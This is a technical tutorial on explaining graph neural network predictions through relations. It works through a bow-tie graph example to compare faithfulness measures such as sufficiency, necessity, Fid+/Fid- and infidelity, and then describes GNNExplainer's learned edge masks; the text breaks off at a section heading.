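# Relational Local Explanations for Graph-Structured Data

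## What is different about explaining a prediction made from a graph?

A local explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model made one particular prediction, such as marking an email as spam. Most local explanation methods treat the input as a list of separate features and score each one. This scheme fits badly when the input is a graph, which is a set of entities with links between them, such as atoms joined by bonds, papers joined by citations, or bank accounts joined by payments. A model that takes a graph as input uses the links as well as the properties of each entity, and its prediction often depends on several links in combination. A relational local explanation describes the reasons for one prediction in terms of relations (pairs, edges, subgraphs, paths or rules) instead of individual features.

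Suppose a model predicts that a molecule is a mutagen, a substance that damages DNA. A list of important atoms would not help a chemist much, because the same atoms occur in harmless compounds. The chemist wants to know which atoms, bonded in which way, led to the prediction. In the tutorial *GNN Explainers 2.0*, Khan, Ke and colleagues phrase this as the question of which toxicophore (the part of a molecule that makes it toxic) occurs in mutagens. The models being explained are mostly graph neural networks (GNNs), and a method that explains a model after it has been trained is called an explainer.

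### What one score per feature leaves out

The methods for graphs grew out of methods for ordinary inputs, two of which come up often. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME deletes random sets of words from the text and runs the classifier on each altered version. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original. The linear model is a surrogate, a model that approximates the classifier near one input, and its coefficients for a handful of words are the explanation. In one example, a classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out examples, but LIME revealed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

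SHAP starts from a condition on the scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and several other methods all produce an explanation of the same form,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the feature's score. They required, among other things, that the scores add up to the model's actual output, and proved that only one set of scores meets all their conditions: the Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. To compute them, add the features one at a time in some order, note how much the expected output changes as each one arrives, and average over all orders.

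Both methods return one number per feature, which cannot show that two features matter only together. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where the three features are independent and have mean zero. At the point (1, 1, 1), the output is 3. Adding $X_2$ before $X_3$ changes nothing, because the expected value of the product is still zero, so whichever of the two is added second is credited with the full 2. Averaged over all orders, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each get 1, the same as $X_1$, which contributes on its own.

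The function $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ also outputs 3 at the same point, and its scores are again 1, 1 and 1. Yet the two functions behave differently near the input. Setting $X_2$ to zero lowers the second function's output by 1 and the first's by 2, and in the first function it also makes $X_3$ irrelevant. The scores divide the total correctly in both cases but don't distinguish the two functions. LIME has the same limitation because its linear surrogate has no term for a pair of features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

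A simple quantity does separate the two functions. Write $F(T)$ for the output when only the features in the set $T$ are present. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, build their measure of interaction from the second difference

$$\delta_{ij}F(T) = F(T \cup \{i,j\}) - F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T \cup \{j\}) + F(T).$$

This is zero when adding $j$ has the same effect whether or not $i$ is already there. For $X_2$ and $X_3$, with $T$ empty, it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 in the first function and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the second. Language has many cases like the first. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of negation. The effect of "not" on a judgement of sentiment depends on the word it modifies, and they say that a model in which the two words show no interaction "needs fixing".

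*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes how scoring pairs of features changes an explanation from a vector of values to a matrix. In *Relational Local Explanations*, Borisov and Kasneci (2022) define a relational local explanation as a symmetric matrix whose cell $(i, j)$ holds the interaction between features $i$ and $j$. They worked with images and text, where someone must first decide what the related parts are, so they cut images into patches and treated words as the nodes of a graph. Graph data already includes the relations. These relations can also involve groups larger than two, so a matrix of pairs is only the smallest kind of relational explanation.

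### Graphs and the networks that use them

A graph consists of entities, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its node features. A computer represents a graph as two tables: the feature matrix $X$, with one row per node, and the adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. For example, Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora, a graph with 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, in their experiments for *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Cora's nodes are scientific papers, the features record which words occur in each paper, and the edges are citations, which Kipf and Welling treated as having no direction.

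A much smaller graph is easier to think about. Suppose it has six nodes, x, a, b, c, d and p, and seven edges, xa, ab, bx, xc, cd, dx and dp. The triangles xab and xcd share the node x, forming a bow tie, and the edge dp connects p to d.

Models make three kinds of prediction from such data. In node classification, the model labels a single node, for example by assigning a topic to a paper in Cora. In link prediction, it estimates whether an edge exists between two nodes, such as a drug and a disease it might treat. In graph classification, it labels a whole graph, for example by classifying a molecule as mutagenic or non-mutagenic.

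In all three cases, the prediction about one entity can depend on facts about another. Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh (2020) argue in *RelEx* that nearly all explainers assume independent instances, which excludes these models. In one of their examples, a model of voters has a rule that if B is married to A, and A votes for candidate C, then B is more likely to vote for C. Scores for B's age and income would miss the reason for the prediction, which is B's marriage to A and A's vote.

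GNNs use the edges through message passing. Each node starts with its own features as its representation, a list of numbers that the network will update. In each layer, every node receives a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up and combines the sum with its own representation. With $h_v^{(l)}$ for the representation of node $v$ after $l$ layers and $N(v)$ for its neighbours, one layer computes

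$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

The function $\psi$ turns a neighbour's representation into a message, $\phi$ does the combining, and training sets the parameters of both. The number $c_{uv}$ is the weight on the message from $u$ to $v$. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) express three common architectures using a slightly more general version of this formula, in which the architectures differ mainly in that weight.

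- In a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, designed, every weight is 1. The node simply adds up its neighbours.
- In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the architecture of Kipf and Welling, the weight is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$. Here $\tilde d$ is the number of neighbours plus one, because a GCN gives every node an edge to itself. In the bow tie the message from a to x has weight $1/\sqrt{3 \times 5}$, about 0.26. The message from d to x has weight $1/\sqrt{4 \times 5}$, about 0.22, and the difference is entirely due to dp, an edge that does not touch x.
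- In a graph attention network (GAT) the weights are learned. The network computes a score for each neighbour from the current representations, and a softmax function turns the scores at $v$ into positive weights that sum to 1. A neighbour's weight therefore depends on which other neighbours are there.

A node classifier predicts a node's label from that node's representation after the last layer. A graph classifier first pools the representations of all nodes, for example by summing them. A link predictor can compare the representations of the two nodes that the link would connect.

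Message passing makes edges depend on one another even before training. Suppose a GNN with three layers classifies node p, and the features of b can influence the result only by travelling from b to x, from x to d and from d to p, one step per layer. Deleting any of the edges bx, dx and dp removes that influence. Because of this wiring, the three edges matter together, much as $X_2$ and $X_3$ did in the product.

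### Two meanings of "local"

The number of layers also determines how much of the graph can affect a prediction. As Xu and colleagues explain, after $k$ layers a node's representation reflects its $k$-hop neighbourhood, which is the part of the graph within $k$ steps of it. For a prediction about one node, this neighbourhood is the computation graph, the part of the graph whose messages can reach the prediction. With two layers, the computation graph of p contains d, c and x. The nodes a and b lie outside it, so changing their features cannot alter the prediction for p. With three layers, the computation graph includes the whole bow tie.

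The word "local" means different things in "local neighbourhood" and "local explanation". A node's local neighbourhood is a region inside a single graph. A local explanation, in the sense of LIME, describes the model's behaviour near one input, where "near" means among slightly altered versions of that input. On a graph, an altered version might be the same graph with two edges missing. Zhang and colleagues use both ideas in one method. They take the neighbourhood of a node, make many altered copies of it, and fit a surrogate to the model's outputs on the copies.

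An explanation can be local because it is about a single prediction or because it is about nearby nodes, and it can easily be local in only one of these senses. An explanation of why a model called a particular molecule a mutagen is about a single prediction, but the computation graph is the entire molecule, so the decisive bond can be anywhere in it. The statement "this model usually gives a paper the topic of the papers it cites" is about adjacent nodes, but it is a global explanation because it describes the model's behaviour in general. In "relational local explanation", "local" means that the explanation is about a single prediction.

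### A classifier whose reasons are known

Explanations are easier to judge when nobody disputes the reasons for the classifier's output. Suppose the input is the bow tie and the classifier is a rule, not a trained GNN, that returns positive if the graph contains a triangle.

*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) gives a good reason for that choice. It proves that standard message-passing networks cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes (an induced copy includes every edge that the graph has among the chosen nodes). For each such pattern, there are two graphs with different numbers of copies that no network of this kind can tell apart. For triangles, one such pair is a graph made of two separate triangles and a single ring of six nodes, provided all nodes have the same features. Every node in both graphs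 has exactly two neighbours with features identical to its own, so all twelve nodes have the same representation after every layer. Pooling then gives the same result for both graphs, and the network must return the same answer for both even though only the first contains triangles.

A GNN could still do well on a particular dataset if graphs with triangles also tended to have a feature that message passing can detect, such as more edges per node. But the model's predictions would then depend on that feature rather than on the triangles, so an explanation that pointed to a triangle would be wrong about the model even if it looked sensible. This problem does not arise with the stated rule.

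The bow tie satisfies the rule twice, once with each triangle. Deleting any single edge leaves at least one triangle intact, so the answer stays positive. It turns negative only when both triangles are broken, for example by deleting xa and cd. An explainer that scored each edge by deleting it alone would therefore give all seven edges zero, and would not distinguish the six triangle edges from dp, which is irrelevant. Shapley values do better because they give the six triangle edges equal credit and dp none, but six equal scores do not show which edges form a triangle together.

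Graph explainers use different units to get around this. Khan and colleagues sort methods by whether they output nodes, edges or subgraphs. They also describe GraphSHAP, which scores whole motifs, small recurring patterns such as a triangle. Other options are rules and walks, which are sequences of steps along edges. An explanation in any of these units correctly accounts for the positive answer for the bow tie, but leaves some question about it unanswered.

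| Unit | Account of the positive answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature pair (here, two edges) | ab and bx: with only xa in place, neither completes a triangle without the other | That xa is needed too, and that xcd exists |
| Node | x: the only node whose deletion makes the answer negative | Which of its four edges matter, and how |
| Edge | xa, ab, bx, xc, cd and dx count equally, dp not at all | Which edges belong together |
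| Subgraph | xa, ab and bx: enough for a positive answer by themselves | That xcd would have been enough as well |
| Walk | x to a to b to x: three steps that return to the start | That xcd allows the same, and that the choice of start and direction makes six walks out of one triangle |
| Rule | If u and v, v and w, and w and u are all joined, the answer is positive | Which nodes satisfied the condition here |

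Which row is correct depends on what the explanation should be faithful to. Someone who wants to know what would change the prediction will prefer x, and someone who wants to know what was enough to produce it will prefer a triangle.

Computation is also a difficulty, because the number of edge sets grows exponentially with the number of edges. The bow tie has 7 edges, 21 pairs of edges and 127 non-empty sets of edges. A graph with 30 edges is not large, but it has over a billion non-empty sets. An explainer that works with subgraphs therefore cannot try them all on a graph of realistic size, and has to search or approximate.

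### The data behind most tests

Researchers test explainers mainly on two kinds of data, and Di Mauro and colleagues used both. In synthetic sets such as BA-2Motifs, the designers generate random graphs, plant a motif in each and make the label depend on it, so they know in advance which edges a good explanation should mark. In molecular sets such as MUTAG, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds and the label records whether the compound causes mutations. The expected explanation there comes from chemists' beliefs about which groups of atoms cause the mutations.

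## When is an explanation made of relations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used for its prediction. An explanation that marks a group of atoms is unfaithful if the model relied on something else, even if chemists might accept that group as the cause of mutations. Faithfulness is hard to check because a set of marked edges can be read as more than one claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that selecting features can mean that they are enough to support the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. In the bow tie, the triangle xab is enough for the positive answer, but the answer does not depend on it.

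### Sufficiency and necessity

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) define both meanings formally in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. The explanation subgraph is $R$, and its complement, $C$, is everything else in the input graph.

- $R$ is strictly sufficient if no change to $C$ changes the model's output.
- $R$ is strictly necessary if every change to $R$ changes the output.
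- $R$ is strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary.

Suppose edges can only be deleted. The triangle xab is then strictly sufficient in the bow tie, because the answer stays positive whichever of the other four edges are deleted. It is not necessary, because the triangle xcd remains when all three edges of xab are deleted.

Marking both triangles gives six edges that are sufficient, and deleting all six turns the answer negative. But they are not strictly necessary, because deleting xa alone leaves the triangle xcd intact and the answer positive. Of the 63 ways to delete one or more of the six edges, 14 leave a triangle intact.

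No set of edges in the bow tie is strictly faithful, because every edge in such a set would have to change the answer when deleted alone, and no edge does. Azzolin and colleagues remark that the literature tacitly assumes that the truly relevant elements exist. The accurate explanation for the bow tie is "xab or xcd", and a set of edges cannot express the "or". If the edge xc were missing from the input, xab would be the only triangle and would be strictly faithful.

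The verdict also depends on which changes are permitted. The rule returns negative for a graph without triangles. If only edge deletions are permitted, no change can create a triangle, so even an empty explanation is strictly sufficient. If changes may also add nodes and edges, a triangle can always be added, so no explanation is strictly sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues similarly observe that a strictly faithful explanation of a GNN may not exist once a change can add the pattern typical of another class. They recommend permitting every conceivable change to the complement when the stakes are high or an adversary might choose the input, and only deletions otherwise. An explanation that is strictly sufficient when every change is permitted is also strictly sufficient when only deletions are, but the reverse does not always hold.

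### A common template for the measures

The strict definitions are too demanding for a trained GNN. Nobody can try every change to a graph of realistic size, and a tiny shift in one probability would count as a change of output. In practice, researchers try some of the changes and average how far the output moves. Azzolin and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big].$$

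Here the divergence $d(G, G')$ measures how much the model's output for the altered graph $G'$ differs from its output for the original $G$. The distribution $p_R$ generates altered graphs that keep $R$ intact, and $p_C$ generates ones that keep $C$ intact. A good explanation has a low Suf, since changes outside it should have little effect, and a high Nec.

The best-known measures are Fid- and Fid+, which appear in several of the standard software packages for testing GNN explainers. Write $p(\hat y \mid G)$ for the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label $\hat y$, and $G \setminus R$ for the graph without the explanation. For one graph,

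$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = \big|p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid R)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_+ = \big|p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus R)\big|,$$

and the reported score is the average over a dataset. Fid- fits the template with a $p_R$ that always deletes the whole complement, and Fid+ with a $p_C$ that always deletes the whole explanation. Azzolin and colleagues show that other choices of changes and divergence give the other common measures.

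| Measure | Estimates | Change to the graph | Difference counted | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | sufficiency | delete all of the complement | probability of the predicted label | low |
| Unfaithfulness | sufficiency | set the features in the complement to zero | KL divergence between all label probabilities | low |
| Robust Fid- | sufficiency | delete a random part of the complement's edges | probability of the predicted label | low |
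| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | sufficiency | multiply the complement by its relevance scores | whether the predicted label stays the same | high |
| Fid+ | necessity | delete all of the explanation | probability of the predicted label | high |
| Robust Fid+ | necessity | delete a random part of the explanation's edges | probability of the predicted label | high |
| Probability of necessity (PN) | necessity | multiply the explanation by its relevance scores | whether the predicted label changes | high |

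*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) adapted PS and PN from causal inference. In its version, PS is the share of graphs for which the explanation subgraph alone receives the same label as the whole graph, and PN is the share for which the label changes when the explanation subgraph is removed.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all labels: $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) defines unfaithfulness as $1 - \exp(-D_{KL})$, which is 0 for identical outputs and approaches 1 as the divergence grows. Suppose a model gives three labels the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after a change to the complement gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The predicted label and its probability are unchanged,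 so neither Fid- nor PS reflects the change, but the KL divergence is 0.22 and the unfaithfulness is 0.20. This difference matters to someone who uses the ranking of the alternatives, though not to someone who cares only about the top label.

Measures with the same name can also differ. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) defines Fid+ and Fid- without the absolute value, so a rise of 0.2 on one graph cancels a fall of 0.2 on another. *GInX-Eval* (2023) keeps the absolute value but measures the change for the true label, not the predicted one. It also gives a version that counts only whether the model's answer is correct. That version records no change if deleting the explanation moves the model from one wrong label to another, even though its prediction has changed. The predicted label seems the better choice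 when the question is about the model.

The early evidence for Fid+ and Fid- was modest. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the survey that proposed both metrics, compared several explainers with a baseline that gave every edge a random score. Most explainers beat the baseline, and the survey took this as a sign that the metrics were correct. The result shows that the metrics can usually distinguish explainers from random scoring, but a metric could do that and still rank two reasonable explanations in the wrong order.

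For the bow tie, Fid- and Fid+ are easy to calculate by hand if a positive answer counts as 1 and a negative answer as 0. The last column shows the average change from deleting only one randomly chosen edge of the explanation.

| Explanation | Fid- | Fid+ | One edge deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xab and xcd | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| xa and cd | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All seven edges | 0 | 1 | 0 |

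Both triangles together get perfect scores on Fid- and Fid+, even though they are not strictly necessary. So does the whole graph, although it includes the irrelevant edge dp. The necessity score also depends heavily on how many edges are deleted. Deleting two of the six triangle edges at random changes the answer in 9 of the 15 possible cases, for a score of 0.6. Deleting three gives a score of 0.9, and deleting four or more gives 1.

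Averages over sampled changes can also miss a change that strongly affects the output. Azzolin and colleagues give a simple procedure that draws altered graphs and stops when one changes the output by more than a threshold, which proves that the explanation is not strictly sufficient. If the procedure finds no such graph, this doesn't prove that the explanation is strictly sufficient unless it has tried every permitted change. In their own experiments, they drew eight altered graphs per explanation.

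### Combining the two sides

It is easy to make an explanation sufficient or necessary, but harder to make it both. As Tan and colleagues note, the whole graph is always sufficient, since keeping all of it reproduces the prediction, but it explains nothing. Removing a few edges may break the structure the model needs, which makes those edges necessary, but they can still leave most of that structure undescribed. Tan and colleagues give the example of nitrobenzene, a ring of carbon atoms with a nitro group attached. An explainer that looks only for necessary edges may return three of its edges, and one that looks only for sufficient edges may return all of them along with parts of other carbon rings.

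Researchers therefore combine the two sides with a harmonic mean, which is close to the lower of its two inputs. For Fid+ and Fid-, the result is the characterization score,

$$\frac{2 \times \mathrm{Fid}_+ \times (1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-)}{\mathrm{Fid}_+ + (1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-)},$$

which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes as balancing the two requirements. A more general form has a weight for each side. The triangle xab gets 0 because its Fid+ is 0, and both triangles together get 1.

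Tan and colleagues also combine PN and PS using the harmonic mean. In their tests on a subset of the MUTAG molecules, CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction, had a PN of 96% and a PS of 7%. The harmonic mean is 14%, whereas the ordinary average would be 52%. GNNExplainer, which looks for edges that preserve the prediction, had a PN of 72% and a PS of 97%, with a harmonic mean of 83%.

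PN and PS are proportions over a whole dataset, though, so their mean doesn't show how many explanations are both necessary and sufficient. If half of the explanations are sufficient but not necessary and the other half are necessary but not sufficient, the combined score is 50% even though no explanation is both.

Azzolin and colleagues avoid this by defining the mean for each explanation. They first convert both quantities to scores where higher is better, $\exp(-\mathrm{Suf})$ and $1 - \exp(-\mathrm{Nec})$. The conversion makes the numbers harder to interpret. If the divergence cannot exceed 1, as with a difference of probabilities, the sufficiency score is never below 0.37 and the necessity score is never above 0.63. With the changes that Fid- and Fid+ make, both triangles of the bow tie would get 0.77, whereas their characterization score is 1. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a value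 such as 0.5 does not mean the same thing across metrics.

A larger explanation tends to be more sufficient, because it leaves less outside it to change, and less necessary, because it includes more edges that do not matter. In the earlier example of the bow tie without the edge xc, xab is the only triangle among six edges, and necessity can be measured by deleting one random edge of the explanation.

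- The pair xa and ab has a necessity of 1, since losing either edge breaks the triangle. It isn't sufficient, because two edges alone do not form a triangle.
- The triangle xab has a necessity of 1 and is sufficient.
- All six edges together are sufficient, but their necessity is only 0.5, because deleting any of the other three edges has no effect.

Fid+ is 1 in all three cases, so it does not detect the loss, and Azzolin and colleagues prove that it has this weakness in general. The tension between size and necessity is also only a tendency. CF-GNNExplainer marked about 8 edges per molecule and GNNExplainer marked 15, which fits the pattern, but the two methods also have different objectives. Tan and colleagues' explainer, CF², also marked almost 15 edges, with a PN of 97% and a PS of 100%. It had some advantage because its training objective rewards nearly the same two properties that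 PN and PS measure.

### When edge scores are predictions

Many explainers give each edge a score and leave it to the user to decide where to draw the line. To apply Fid+ or Fid-, one has to cut the scores off at some threshold, and everything else about them is lost. Infidelity uses the scores themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it for ordinary features, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to adjacency matrices in *RelEx*. With $\Phi_{ij}$ for the score of the edge between $i$ and $j$, and $I$ for a matrix that marks the edges to delete,

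$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\Phi_{ij} - \big(f(A) - f(A - I)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The sum of the deleted edges' scores predicts how far the output will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction, so lower is better.

The template of Azzolin and colleagues does not cover infidelity, but a broader one by Shanklin and colleagues does. It describes a measure by which altered inputs it uses, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the assessments. Fid+ uses the explanation to determine which altered graph to test, whereas infidelity takes altered graphs from a distribution chosen in advance and uses the explanation to predict the fall in the model's output. The two kinds of measure test different claims, so they can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features for which infidelity, a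 sufficiency measure and a necessity measure each rank a different explanation highest.

The result depends on which edges are deleted together. The following scores have the least infidelity for the bow tie when each edge is counted once.

- If the test deletes one edge at a time, the output never changes, so a score of zero for every edge has an infidelity of exactly zero.
- If the test deletes the whole graph, the output falls by 1, and any scores that add up to 1 are perfect, including a score of 1 for dp and 0 for the rest.
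- If the test deletes random pairs, the best scores are 0.3 for each triangle edge and −0.3 for dp.

The edge dp has no effect on the answer, but it gets a score of −0.3 because deleting it together with xa changes nothing, so its score has to cancel the 0.3 for xa. Even these scores predict a fall of 0.6 for every pair of triangle edges, when the true fall is 1 if the edges come from different triangles and 0 if they come from the same one.

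Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods minimise infidelity, each for its own distribution of changes. Removing one feature at a time gives the occlusion scores, which record the effect of each removal. Vanishingly small changes give the gradient. A particular weighting over sets of features gives the Shapley values, which in the bow tie are 1/6 for each triangle edge and 0 for dp. Infidelity therefore cannot show which of these methods is the most faithful without first choosing which changes matter, and that choice favours one of them.

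Edge masks assign each edge a weight between 0 and 1. In practice, a mask can also do badly on infidelity because of its scale, even when it selects the right edges. Suppose a mask has the value 1 on all six triangle edges. Treated as a prediction, this mask implies that deleting both triangles lowers the output by 6, but the output can fall by at most 1.

### Faithful, plausible and true of the world

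Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people believe to be the right reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with distinguishing it from faithfulness and arguing that work on language models often conflates the two. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the edge scores with a set of edges they believe to be correct. Two such measures can be calculated without running the model. Zhang and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often a correct edge scores higher than an incorrect one. Azzolin and colleagues used the weighted overlap between the scores and the expected edges.

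An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. LIME showed that a classifier of religious posts relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". These are bad reasons for assigning a topic, so reporting them was useful because it exposed a fault in the classifier. When an explanation misses the expected edges, the explainer may be wrong about the model, or the model may have learned the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues reported infidelity alongside plausibility because these two errors are hard to tell apart.

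An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, and someone can produce such explanations deliberately. In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained models to output explanations close to the ones people expected while also relying on attributes that the explanations left out. This matters under US credit law. As Shanklin and colleagues describe, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and these must describe the factors it actually considered or scored. An applicant may find an innocent reason convincing even if the model relied on a protected characteristic.

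The beliefs behind a plausibility score can also be wrong. For MUTAG, earlier work had assumed that both nitro groups (NO₂) and amino groups (NH₂) were the true reasons for mutagenicity. Tan and colleagues checked the paper that published the data and found that amino groups need activation by enzymes to reach their full effect, and that the dataset includes only tests without such activation. They concluded that a nitro group attached to a benzene ring was the only pattern that distinguished the classes. Yet by their count, 1,953 of the 2,401 mutagens in the dataset do not contain it, so a model that classifies those molecules correctly must use something other than the presence of that group. To get a usable standard, they kept only the mutagens that contain the pattern and the non-mutagens that lack it.

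A faithful explanation supports a causal claim about the model. Deleting the nitro group from the input and running the model again shows how the group affects the output, but finding out what the group does in a cell takes a laboratory experiment. Zheng and colleagues make a related distinction between an explainable task, in which a small subgraph contains almost all the information about the true label, and an explainable classifier, in which a small subgraph contains almost all the information about the predicted label. Neither implies the other. For example, a classifier that always returns the same label is trivially explainable, even if the task is not.

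They prove that when a classifier is accurate, an explanation that keeps most of the information about the predicted label also keeps most of the information about the true label. Suppose there are two labels, the explanation leaves out at most $\zeta$ bits of information about the predicted label, and the classifier errs with probability at most $\epsilon$. The explanation then leaves out at most $\zeta + h(\epsilon)$ bits of information about the true label, where $h$ is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and a perfect explanation of its predictions, the bound is 0.29 bits, compared with the 1 bit carried by a label that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

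The theorem assumes that if a graph contains another graph's explanation subgraph, that subgraph is its explanation too. A graph whose only triangle is xab has xab as its explanation, and a graph whose only triangle is xcd has xcd. The bow tie violates the assumption because it contains both triangles and would need two different explanations. Even where the theorem applies, it concerns information and not causes, so a subgraph that only accompanies the real cause in the data would satisfy it too.

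## How do learned masks find the edges that keep or change a prediction?

The definitions of sufficiency and necessity describe a good explanation but not how to find one, and there are too many edge sets to try them all. Instead of either keeping or deleting each edge, many explainers give it a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights together form an edge mask. The model's output changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent, which is also used to train the GNN, can adjust them.

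### One mask for one prediction

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the best-known explainer of this kind. They started from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With $Y$ for the model's label and $R$ for the explanation subgraph, the aim is

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y, R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = R),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $R$ must stay within a size limit. The trained model doesn't change, so $H(Y)$ is a constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means finding a small subgraph that leaves the model as certain as possible.

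Minimising entropy rewards certainty about any label, so it can select a subgraph that supports the wrong one. Suppose the model predicts "mutagen" for a molecule. It is 90% sure of that label when it sees one subgraph and 99% sure of "non-mutagen" when it sees another. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.08 bits, so the second subgraph scores better. Ying and colleagues also give a practical version that avoids this problem by minimising $-\log p(\hat y \mid R)$, which is small only when the model assigns a high probability to the label being explained.

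To make the search tractable, Ying and colleagues treat $R$ as a random graph in which each edge appears independently with its own probability. Averaging the model's output over many sampled graphs would be slow, so they run the model once on the average graph, where each edge's weight is its probability. For a convex model, a standard inequality guarantees that this gives an upper bound on the quantity they want to minimise. They acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but say the approximation worked well in their experiments.

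The two calculations can differ a lot. For example, if a model scores a triangle by its weakest edge and all three edges have a probability of 0.5, the average graph gets a score of 0.5. But only one sampled graph in eight contains the triangle, so the average score across sampled graphs is 0.125.

With penalties added, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = -\log p\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{(i,j)} \sigma(M_{ij}) + \lambda_2 \sum_{(i,j)} h\big(\sigma(M_{ij})\big).$$

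Here $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each number into a weight between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the adjacency matrix by these weights entry by entry. The middle term is a size penalty that grows with the total weight. The last term uses the binary entropy $h$, which is 1 bit for a weight of 0.5 and 0.08 bits for 0.99, so it pushes weights towards 0 or 1. Explaining one prediction takes four steps.

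1. Take the computation graph of the prediction and give every entry of $M$ a starting value, usually a random one.
2. Run the GNN on the weighted graph and compute the loss.
3. Adjust $M$ by gradient descent, leaving the GNN's own parameters alone, and repeat. Ying and colleagues did this for 100 to 300 rounds.
4. Remove the edges with low weights, using the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of the required size. For a node, keep only the connected piece that contains it.

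The user must choose the size in the last step. Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the planted motif in their synthetic tests, but nobody would know that size for a real prediction.

GNNExplainer also learns a mask over node features. It gives a masked edge a weight close to zero, but it replaces a masked feature with a value drawn from the data, because a feature value of zero can be informative.

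### What the mask finds in the bow tie

The bow-tie rule has no useful gradient, because a small change in a weight does not change a yes-or-no answer. A smooth version of the rule could return the probability that a triangle survives if each edge is kept with a probability equal to its weight:

$$p(w) = 1 - (1 - w_{xa}w_{ab}w_{bx})(1 - w_{xc}w_{cd}w_{dx}).$$

With the size penalty of 0.005 that Ying and colleagues used, keeping both triangles at full weight gives a loss of 0.030, and keeping only one gives 0.015. Keeping the edge dp only adds to the loss, so its weight falls. The best explanation is therefore a single triangle, and xab and xcd are equally good.

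The starting values decide between them. If xab starts with slightly higher weights, its edges have larger gradients and their weights rise faster. Once the weights of xab are close to 1, the edges of xcd barely affect the output, and given enough steps the size penalty lowers their weights. A run with a different random start can end with xcd instead. Both results are valid because each triangle is sufficient, but a user who sees only one run would not learn of the other. If the run stops while all six weights are still high, limiting the explanation to three edges could select xa, ab and xc, which do not form a triangle.

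Intermediate weights cause a separate problem because the GNN was trained on graphs where each edge is either present or absent. If a node in a GIN has four identical neighbours and each edge has a weight of 0.5, the node receives the same sum as from two neighbours at full weight. The mask may then preserve the prediction by making the input equivalent to a different graph. A threshold of 0.4 keeps all four edges and a threshold of 0.6 keeps none, and the model may give another label in both cases. Tan and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of GNNExplainer, as a problem of introduced evidence.

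### One network for many masks

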